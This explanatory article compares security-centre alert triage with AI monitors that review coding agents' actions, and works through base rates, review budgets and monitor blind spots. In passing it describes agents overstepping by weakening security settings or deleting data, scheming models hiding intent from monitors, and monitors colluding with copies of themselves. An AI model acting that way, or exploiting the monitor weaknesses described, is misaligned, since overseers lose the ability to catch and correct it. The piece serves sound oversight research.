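# Lessons from automated security triage for using AI to monitor AI systems

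## How security teams triage alerts and how AI monitors watch agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computers for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detector that something matched a suspicious pattern. Detectors raise more alerts than people can investigate, so analysts triage them by quickly deciding which to close, investigate or escalate to a more senior colleague. Security teams have worked roughly this way for decades.

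Companies that run AI agents have recently arrived at a similar arrangement. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A coding agent, for instance, edits files, runs commands and connects to servers, often for hours unsupervised. Since people cannot check each step, developers use a second model, called an AI monitor, to read the agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flag or block what looks wrong. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares this work directly with security, noting that security teams had decades to develop shared tools and a sense of what to log, and that the builders of agent monitoring will not have that long. If the two jobs are similar enough, the long record of SOCs is evidence about where AI monitoring will fail.

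### One alert through a security centre

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department starts PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, and passes it an encoded command. Software on the laptop logs the event, recording the time, the user, the program that launched PowerShell and the command. Large enterprises take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026).

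The record goes to a central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which pools logs from the whole organisation and runs detection rules over them. A detection rule is a written condition, here something like "PowerShell started with an encoded command". Attackers encode commands to hide them from simple text searches, but administrators also do it to avoid problems with quotation marks. The rule matches in both cases, and the system adds an alert to the queue with a severity score.

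A first-line analyst opens the alert. According to Rapid7, a security vendor, this analyst follows a playbook to decide whether the alert is benign, needs watching, or should be escalated. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reasoning into steps. The analyst first judges whether the alert is relevant, then looks for related signals, gathers context, and finally weighs the evidence that someone has broken in. In the PowerShell case, the analyst decodes the command, finds that it installs a printer driver, and sees that the company's software-distribution server ran the same command on forty other laptops that night. The analyst closes the alert as a benign trigger, meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation.

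If the command had fetched a program from an unfamiliar address, the analyst would have escalated the alert. Second-tier analysts investigate incidents and may disconnect the laptop from the network. Third-tier analysts do forensics and look for intruders who triggered no alert.

The printer script will run again next month, so after the alert is closed, an engineer may write an exclusion into the rule. An exclusion is an exception that stops the rule from alerting in a given circumstance, in this case when the distribution server launched the command. This keeps forty alerts out of the queue, but it also lets an intruder who takes over the distribution server run encoded commands without setting off this rule.

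Automation has reached all of these steps. Fixed rules have long handled detection, and scripts carry out routine responses. Machine learning is used between the two, and a survey by Ndichu and colleagues groups these systems by where they act. Some filter out probable false alerts before anyone sees them, some rank the queue, and others group alerts that belong to the same attack. Language models now help at every stage. Only a small subset of the survey's 87 core studies tested anything in a working SOC, so the research shows more about what engineers can build than about how well it works in practice.

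Language models entered SOCs as aids. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help in reading raw technical records such as commands, or in polishing their prose, and they kept the verdicts for themselves. (They had little choice: the model had no connection to the firm's internal systems.)

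Vendors now offer much more than that. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes a preview product that investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence. Microsoft's coordinated security agents went on general release in November 2026, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). The company's Triage Agent takes on about 80% of the alerts from its Defender security software, according to a Russian news report, *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026). That figure measures the agent's workload, not how many of its verdicts were right. Some products also act on their verdicts. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) describes an agent that contains high-confidence threats to user accounts by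 itself.

High alert volumes help explain the demand for automated triage. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Assuming a modest ten minutes per alert, reviewing 3,000 would take about 62 eight-hour shifts. Every SOC therefore has a review budget, a number or share of events it can examine closely, even if nobody has written it down.

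### One action through an AI monitor

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can edit the project's files and run commands but cannot reach the internet. It concludes that a library is missing and proposes to download an installation script from a website and run it. The sandbox blocks the download, so the agent must request permission.

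Until recently that request went to the developer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of its coding agent Codex, describes sending it to a separate reviewer agent instead. The reviewer receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action up for approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic gives its own reviewing model even less, only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. There is a plausible case for withholding an agent's reasoning and messages, since an agent that has talked itself into a shortcut might also persuade its reviewer. But the reviewer then loses what may be the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

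If the Codex reviewer approves the request, the script runs. If it denies the request, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must then find a materially safer path, such as the project's usual package source, or stop and ask the developer. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. The developer can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer still checks that retry.

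Anthropic splits the review into two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer on whether to block, and the model reasons at length only about actions that the filter flags. A SOC similarly runs simple rules over everything and reserves closer scrutiny for what remains. Srikumar and Nguyen give figures for a related system, Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs. Running a light check on all traffic and a fuller analysis only on the suspicious share cut the added computation from 23% to about 1%.

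Review at the sandbox's edge covers only actions that cross it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. They state explicitly that the system offers no protection against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

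Other monitors run after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual process, in which a monitor reads agents' transcripts and flags the suspicious ones, and people then judge those and choose a response. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor examined sessions after they ended and could read the agents' internal reasoning as well as their tool use. By October the company had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order: probes that read the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. These layers resemble the tiers of a security team, except that people staff only the last one.

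A monitor's options depend on whether it runs before or after the agent acts. Beforehand, it can allow the action, block it, or pause the agent until a person responds. Afterwards, it cannot prevent the action, but it can escalate to a person, who may halt the agent and repair the damage.

| | Security centre | AI monitor for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watched party | Users and machines on a network, with perhaps an intruder among them | A trained model at work on a user's task |
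| Detector | Written rules and statistical models that run over logs | A language model that reads actions and sometimes reasoning |
| Reviewer | Tiers of human analysts, now often behind AI agents | A slower or more thorough model, then the user or company staff |
| Cost of a false alert | An analyst's time; a locked account or isolated laptop where the response is automatic | A stalled task, and a user with a reason to switch the monitor off |
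| Cost of a miss | The intruder stays in and goes further | Leaked secrets or deleted data; at an AI developer, possibly sabotaged safety research |

### Four outcomes and three rates

A verdict on an event can turn out in four ways. The detector may flag a harmful event (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative, or miss). It may flag a harmless event (a false positive) or pass it (a true negative). Here are invented counts for 1,000 agent actions:

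| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful events that the detector flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful (18 of 67, or about 27%). Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful (2% here), and it falls as harmful events get rarer.

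It helps to check the denominator of any published figure, because "false-positive rate" can refer to different quantities. People sometimes use it for the share of alerts that are false, which here is 49 out of 67, or 73%, rather than the 5% false-positive rate. Ndichu and colleagues use it for the share of benign *alerts* that an analyst wrongly labels malicious, so they measure errors made after the detector has run. Benign triggers also cause confusion. An engineer can fairly say that the rule worked when it flagged the printer driver, but the driver was harmless, so the alert counts as one of the 49 false alerts in the table above.

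The table also describes only one detector, while real systems chain several. If a reviewer looks at the 18 true positives and gives 4 of them a benign verdict, a ruling that the event is harmless, the whole system has caught 14 of 20, or 70%, even though the detector caught 18. GovAI criticizes Anthropic's published figures on these grounds. They include the rate at which monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

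### Three problems, and where the comparison might break

The most familiar problem in SOCs is false alerts, which use up reviewers' time and push people towards crude fixes. Coding agents have already caused a similar problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI, faced with constant approval requests, had set Codex to allow any command beginning with the word "python", which is a very broad exclusion.

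A less noticeable problem is deference, which means accepting an automated verdict without checking it enough to notice an error. In people, this is usually called automation bias. It matters more when the verdict comes with an explanation and evidence, as it does in newer SOC products. The remaining problem is evasion, in which the watched party learns what the detector looks for and avoids it.

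All three could be different for AI monitors. Unlike a hostile intruder, a coding agent is mostly trying to help. One danger OpenAI tests for is overeagerness, where an agent weakens a security setting or deletes something irreplaceable to get the task done. This is closer to carelessness than to an attack, though attackers can still use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. Developers can also retrain an agent, which no SOC can do to an intruder. Retraining may remove a bad habit, or it may teach the agent to hide the habit from the monitor. OpenAI's October account of its monitoring treats the risk of hiding as a problem in its own right.

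The monitor may also be closely related to the agent it watches, as in Codex, where the reviewer is itself a Codex agent. Models with similar training may share blind spots, and a model with aims of its own might deliberately not report a copy of itself. A SOC has no equivalent, except perhaps an analyst who is working with the intruder. Developers have a reason to accept the risk, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting danger and at working out what the user wanted.

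AI monitors seem to have an advantage over a security operations centre (SOC) because their logs are fuller. An agent's transcript can include the reasoning behind each action, whereas a SOC has to infer an intruder's purpose from traces. But fuller logs take more reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to do much of the reading, and then had to worry about whether those models were reporting accurately.

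Software also does not tire, whereas analysts can become less accurate over the course of a shift, which Ndichu and colleagues define as one component of alert fatigue. But a tired analyst's mistakes vary from day to day, while a model that misjudges a certain kind of request will tend to misjudge it every time, for every agent it watches. People, who do get tired, must still review the cases that a monitor escalates, and Srikumar and Nguyen point out that these reviewers need to know the business as well as how to sort alerts.

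## Why most alerts about rare events are false

A detector can be wrong about very few events and still raise mostly false alerts. This happens when harmful events are so rare that even a small fraction of the harmless ones outnumbers them. How bad it gets depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Of all events, a share *bd* are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

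$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For the earlier table of 1,000 agent actions, it gives 0.018 / 0.067, the same 27% as the counts did. The ratio of true to false alerts is often easier to think with:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

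The first factor describes the traffic and the second describes the detector. Since *d* cannot exceed 1, an engineer with a decent detector must lower *f* to improve the ratio much.

People tend to forget how rare an event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

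Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which together write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, would produce about 20 harmful records, or 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every harmful record and flags only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones would raise 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, so a third of its alerts would be false. If it caught only 70% of the harmful records, precision would fall only slightly, from two thirds to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, precision would drop to 17% even with perfect detection.

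Most detectors of the time fell short of that standard. Axelsson compared published test results with it and found that several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) put the false-positive rate of most machine-learning detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

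### A million agent actions a day

In an illustrative case, a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful (the same 2 in 100,000). The monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate is fairly generous, since researchers often test such monitors at 5% or 10%. Each day the monitor raises 16 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 313 is real. At ten minutes an alert, reading them all would take about 105 eight-hour shifts every day.

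Better detection barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 20 harmful actions would still raise the same 5,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the company would have to cut the false alerts to 16. Out of 999,980 harmless actions, that is a false-positive rate of about 1.6 in 100,000, some 300 times lower than the monitor's original rate.

The monitor is still useful. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by *d*/*f*, which is 160 here. Someone who reads only the flagged actions sees 80% of the harm while reading half a percent of the traffic. But half a percent is still far too much to read, and nearly all of it is harmless.

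A benign verdict from the same monitor carries much less information. Without monitoring, 99.998% of actions are harmless, and among those the monitor passes, 99.9996% are. Axelsson noticed the same effect and called it the fallacy in reverse. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9996% figure, but a customer with no monitor would be nearly as well off by that measure.

### What counts as one event

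All these rates depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event and admitted to having avoided the issue. The choice can change the result greatly, as Erbacher's calculation shows. Erbacher counted every packet as an event on a network with 2.5 terabytes of inbound traffic a day, and assumed that 0.37% of packets would cause a false alert. That comes to about 442,000 false alerts an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift.

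No organisation would staff such a centre, and it probably wouldn't need to, because one odd connection sends many packets and an analyst can dismiss them together. Erbacher concedes that counting sessions instead of packets makes the problem smaller. The calculation is therefore more useful as a warning against converting a percentage into a workload without checking what it is a percentage of.

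With agents, the usual mistake is to quote a false-positive rate per action when the user cares about the whole task. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the probability that a harmless task sets off at least one alarm as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of independent checks and *p* is the false-positive rate of each. At 5% per check, that is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. The monitor in the worked case has a rate of only 0.5%, but it would still flag something in about 39% of harmless sessions that run to 100 actions, and would interrupt those sessions if it blocks what it flags.

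In practice, flags cluster in the same episodes, so somewhat fewer episodes are flagged than if flags were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. A per-call rate therefore gives the number of calls to review but not the number of tasks the monitor would halt.

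### What a second reviewer can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy is to check the alerts again before anyone acts on them. Suppose a second reviewer sees only the flagged actions and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. On average, 14.4 of the 16 true alerts and 500 of the 5,000 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.3% to 2.8%, and the queue shrinks by about 90%. The detection rate falls from 80% to 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

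Adding more reviewers of the same quality continues the pattern, provided that their errors are independent:

| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 16.0 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 80% |
| One reviewer | 14.4 | 500 | 2.8% | 72% |
| Two reviewers | 13.0 | 50 | 21% | 65% |
| Three reviewers | 11.7 | 5 | 70% | 58% |

After three reviewers, the queue is short and most of its alerts are correct, but more than eight of the day's 20 harmful actions have been missed. The monitor never flagged four of those. No reviewer who sees only flagged cases can recover them, so the whole chain can catch at most the 80% of harmful actions that the monitor flags.

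A company can find harm the monitor missed only by checking traffic the monitor passed. One way is to run a second monitor over all the traffic and investigate whatever either one flags. Two independent monitors of this quality would together catch 96% of the harm but would nearly double the false alerts.

Another way is to sample the unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review of unflagged ones. But the study assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, which makes the problem much easier. In the agent case, only four of the roughly 995,000 actions that the monitor passed are ones it should have caught. A team that read 1,000 passed actions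 at random every day would find a missed one about every eight months.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates the same trade-off for a security operations center with limited staff. The model has three detectors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and raises an alert when any one of them fires. Together the detectors catch 98.4% of attacks and flag 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews some share of the alerts, keeping 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. When that share rises from 12% to 100%, the system's false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7% and its detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, so the share of remaining alerts that are real rises from about 14% to 72%.

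Aljumaily and colleagues read this result as an argument against reviewing everything, but it depends on their explicit assumption that the system acts automatically on every alert nobody reviews. Under that assumption, review can lose true alerts but can't add any. In a SOC where unread alerts just sit in the queue, reviewing 12% of them would catch about 11% of attacks, and every additional review would help. The paper's equations also don't quite support its proposal that the best amount of review lies somewhere in the middle, because both rates change in a straight line with the share reviewed. If a miss, a false alarm and an analyst's time each have a fixed cost, the best policy is to review either nothing or as much as the staff can manage.

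The simulation may understate the value of human review, even where most action is automatic, because it picks alerts for review at random, whereas a sensible team would choose them by score. It also uses no data from a real SOC. The multiplication still carries over. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true alerts, the system loses 10% of the detections that reviewer handles.

### Review budgets and the saturation floor

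A team with a fixed number of reviewers must decide how many alerts it can read, then set the monitor's threshold, the score at which an action triggers an alert, to produce about that many. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express this review budget as a cap on the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor may flag. They allow 10%, and note that earlier work on monitoring untrusted models allowed 2%. When harm is rare, nearly all flagged transcripts are harmless, so in practice this cap limits the total number of flags.

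Some monitors cannot meet a reasonable budget at any threshold. Language-model monitors commonly give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Suppose 15% of harmless transcripts score a 10. Then even the strictest threshold, which flags only 10s, flags 15% of harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor, and the monitor cannot meet any budget below it.

The measured floors were often high. Four of the monitor designs, which put worked examples in the prompt of Google's open model Gemma 4, had floors of 10% to 31% on attacks where a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Yet these designs ranked transcripts well. Their AUC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, was between 0.84 and 0.93 (chance would give 0.5). At a 2% budget, five of the six combinations of core Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable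 threshold.

Coarse scores cause a similar problem. One monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts at a threshold of 9 and none at a threshold of 10, with no setting in between. Only the threshold of 10 stayed within the 10% budget, and at that threshold the monitor caught just 55% of the attacks.

Occasionally a monitor has a high floor because it is rating the wrong thing. In the benchmark's prompt-injection tests, every transcript contained a planted malicious instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignored it. A Gemma monitor that rated the intent of the whole conversation could not flag fewer than 63% of the harmless transcripts. When the researchers had it rate the agent's latest action instead, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the budget.

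A team can get below the floor by reviewing a random selection of the top scores. Axelsson describes such randomised detectors, though only as a yardstick for judging others. With a floor of 10% and a budget of 2%, the team would read one top-scoring transcript in five and find only a fifth of the harm among them. Finer scores would be better, if the monitor's extra precision meant anything. (Pramod and colleagues already averaged five samples per score for most of their models, and these still hit floors.)

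A high AUC can also hide failures unrelated to ties. Gao tested a probe on an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which attempted each task ten times after reading planted instructions. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. Thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 10% produced them in 19% to 20% of test cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases before the test and so labels the evidence insufficient, but missing all 38 is hard to attribute to chance.

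Checking that a false-positive rate is very low also takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false positives at or below 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. For the rate of 1.6 in 100,000 from the agent example, it requires about 187,000. Those cases must resemble the traffic the monitor will handle, which is probably the harder requirement.

### Why benchmark precision says little about deployment

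Benchmark builders include many harmful examples because they need them to measure a monitor's detection rate. In their tests on split-up requests, for example, Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on 1,164 harmful transcripts and 525 harmless ones. This is reasonable for measuring detection, but it makes precision nearly meaningless. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the monitor from the agent example would raise 800 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 99.4%. In deployment, where harmful actions are rare, its precision is 0.3%, even though its error rates are the same.

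Pramod and colleagues avoid this by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive budget. They also leave out the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, because it has the same problem. Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which there is one attack per hundred harmless events. Even a detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives then produces 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones. The paper also reports a survey of security-paper authors, in which 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in the field.

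Accuracy is an even worse measure, because a detector that never raises an alert would correctly classify 99.998% of the actions in the agent example. Erbacher found several incompatible formulas for the "false alarm rate", including one that counts misses.

Detection and false-positive rates carry over to deployment better than precision does, but only if the benchmark's harmless cases are as varied as real ones. In the main evaluation of the 1990s, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, and so had never tested the detectors on unfamiliar harmless events. For the same reason, an AI monitor tested on tidy, simulated office tasks might look better than it is.

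### Where the argument weakens

The base-rate argument is arithmetic, so only its inputs can be disputed, and the harm rate is the least certain of them. Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective, and the rate of 20 harmful actions in a million is an assumption. Companies can't easily measure the real rate, because they would need to know how many harmful actions the monitor missed. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate of its internal monitor on real, open-ended traffic.

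Most alerts can be true if the target is frequent minor misconduct. Suppose that agents overstep in some small way in 1% of their actions, perhaps by editing a file outside the task. The same monitor then raises 8,000 true alerts and 4,950 false ones. The company still has to deal with about 13,000 alerts a day, and it would do better to retrain the agent than to read them.

The harm rate can also change. An agent that has developed a new harmful behavior, or been affected by an injection attack, may repeat the same harmful action many times. On a day with 2,000 harmful actions instead of 20, about a quarter of the alerts would be true. But reviewers might not notice the change after months in which only one alert in 313 was real. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

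Errors may not be independent, which can make false alerts easier or harder to deal with. False alerts with a common cause take less work than their number suggests, because an analyst who understands one understands them all. But a second reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor removes fewer false alerts than the table above implies. If it finds the same innocent actions suspicious, it might keep half of the false alerts instead of a tenth, leaving 2,500. This matters most where one language model checks another, because models tend to share errors.

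*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alert and ignoring them all. If a second signal about the same suspect is as informative as the first and independent of it, it multiplies the odds that the alarm is true by another 160. In the agent example, that leaves about one true alarm for every two false ones. Waiting can work against an intruder who lingers, but it doesn't help against an agent that deletes a database in one command.

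Finally, precision does not reflect how serious each kind of error is. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems, treats a miss as worse than a false positive. A miss means the agent has already gone beyond what it was allowed to attack, while a false positive only sends a legitimate action to a person for review, although enough of these will wear the reviewer down. On this view, a team should keep reading alerts as long as the harm this prevents outweighs the time it takes. If one alert in 313 is true, the reviewer recognises it, and reading each alert takes $10 of the reviewer's time, then each harmful action found costs about $3,100, which is well worth paying if the action would have leaked a customer database.

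AI review could lower the price much further. At an assumed ten cents an alert, a model could read the day's 5,000 alerts for about $500, or $31 for each true one. The price depends on how much the model has to read. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole transcript at each step, its cost grows roughly with the square of the transcript's length. At ten cents an alert, a company could tolerate a precision of 0.3%, and false alerts would stop being the main constraint wherever a model rather than a person reads them. Misses would then matter more, because even if the company paid for three more models to read every alert, none of them would see the four harmful actions that the monitor failed to flag.

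## What alerts turn out to be in working security centres

The arithmetic so far has counted benign triggers as false alerts, but unlike a detector's mistakes, they would remain even if the detector were more accurate. For example, when a company hires testers to probe its network for weak points, their probes set off the same rules as an intruder's would. If benign triggers make up much of the queue, better detection alone can't shorten it by much.

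### Four years of alerts at one supercomputing centre

Few SOCs let outsiders count their alerts, but the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois did. Nine people ran it, and it watched thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 115,617,526 alerts that the SOC's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The monitor raised over 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Better-tuned rules probably explain part of the drop, and a botnet's scanning had inflated the 2018 figures.

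In 2020 the SOC also began using a router that automatically blocks addresses whose traffic matches a high-confidence attack pattern. The router handled 45% of the later alerts, which still left nearly 13,800 a day for people. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 287 eight-hour shifts a day, so nine people cannot have read them one at a time.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause:

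| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | Lists and filters that they built with two of the SOC's analysts |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | The router blocked it, and they found no benign explanation |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | Everything left over |
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | It shared an address and a date with a confirmed incident |

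The researchers and the two analysts searched each category of alerts for benign triggers. They listed the centre's own vulnerability scanners, the addresses of outside security testers, and old systems whose weak encryption the centre had decided to tolerate. They also listed joint projects whose websites use another organisation's domain name but run on NCSA machines, which the monitor flags as a sign of a compromised computer. A program could match alerts against most of these lists, but people had to write the lists and sometimes ask a user or an administrator whether a machine was supposed to behave as it did. The researchers counted an alert as benign only when the evidence was clear, so they treat 48.91% as a minimum.

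The benign trigger category is broader than its name suggests. About 2.7 million of its 7.1 million alerts were notices, mostly of logging failures, that had nothing to do with attacks. The remaining benign triggers make up about 30% of all alerts. Of these, 2.7 million came from the outside testers, and 92% of the testers' alerts concerned Log4j, a piece of logging software in which a severe flaw had come to light in late 2021. One burst of authorised testing therefore produced about a sixth of all the alerts in nineteen months. The shares would probably differ in another period, let alone at another SOC.

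The figure for failed attacks depends on which alerts the router blocked. The researchers started with all the blocked alerts and removed those with a benign explanation, which by their figures were about 39%. Many of these were probably the testers' scans, so blocking them may have done little damage. Nearly all the remaining alerts came from scanning, in which someone tries many addresses to see which ones respond. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router.

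The table has no separate row for detector errors. The unknowns include these errors, benign triggers that nobody recognised, and perhaps some attacks that the SOC missed. If the other labels are right, at most 24% of the alerts were false in the strict sense that the rule misidentified the activity.

### Matching alerts to break-ins

Yang and colleagues identified true attacks from the SOC's 227 incident reports, which went back to 2002. The reports were free text, so two researchers spent one to two months reading them and extracting the dates, addresses and methods. Eleven of the attacks fell within the period of the alert data. For each, the researchers looked for alerts on the same day that involved the addresses of the attacker or any compromised machines. This method would miss an alert about an address that the report's writer never found, or one that came a day early.

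The monitor raised alerts for seven of the eleven attacks. Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that they matched five of the seven to actual alerts, while for the other two the incident reports mention alerts but the logs are missing. The four attacks without a relevant alert were mostly quiet, such as stealing credentials or meeting notes through a real user's account. The account's owner reported the attack in two cases, and the SOC learned of the other two from other people or tools.

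Seven out of eleven is a detection rate of 64%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The eleven also include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and counting any that nobody noticed would lower the rate.

Even when the monitor helped, it usually reacted to what the intruder did after getting in. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password, which triggered no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines, which triggered many. An analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off about three and a half hours after the first alert.

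That attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the table's last row, so the figure of 0.01% mostly reflects one attack. The other two attacks in the same period produced 13 alerts, or about one in every 1.1 million. In one of them, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's machines, which set off just one of that day's 24,921 alerts. The SOC had written the rule behind that alert because an earlier mining case had set off none.

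Yang and colleagues tried to make such alerts easier to find by scoring each machine on how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day. The machines in all three attacks were outliers. Three attacks are too few to show that a SOC could rank its queue this way, but the idea is easy to test.

The SOC's attempt to reduce noise also created a problem for the project. The monitor merges many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary that omits the list of machines scanned. To recover that list, the researchers had to search the network's connection logs, which are several orders of magnitude larger than the alert log and are kept for only two years. The 14.4 million alerts then expanded to 49 million. A team that discards detail to shorten its queue may be unable to work out later what the alerts were about.

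### What analysts mean by a false positive

The term "benign trigger" comes from analysts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 2 disagreed. But respondents were evenly divided on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks.

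In interviews, several analysts distinguished between two complaints, false alarms and benign triggers. A false alarm is an alert the tool raises by mistake, with no security event behind it. A benign trigger is a correct alert about something the organisation has a business reason to accept. One analyst described rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rules were always right, but they produced a flood of alerts because many companies run outdated Java and have no plans to stop.

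The distinction between a benign trigger and a false alarm is not always clear. The same analyst had a customer that sold furniture, and whenever the customer sold a drop table (apparently one with a folding side), an alert reported SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database. The alert was strictly a benign trigger because the rule had correctly matched its text, but it was just as much a false alarm because there was no database command.

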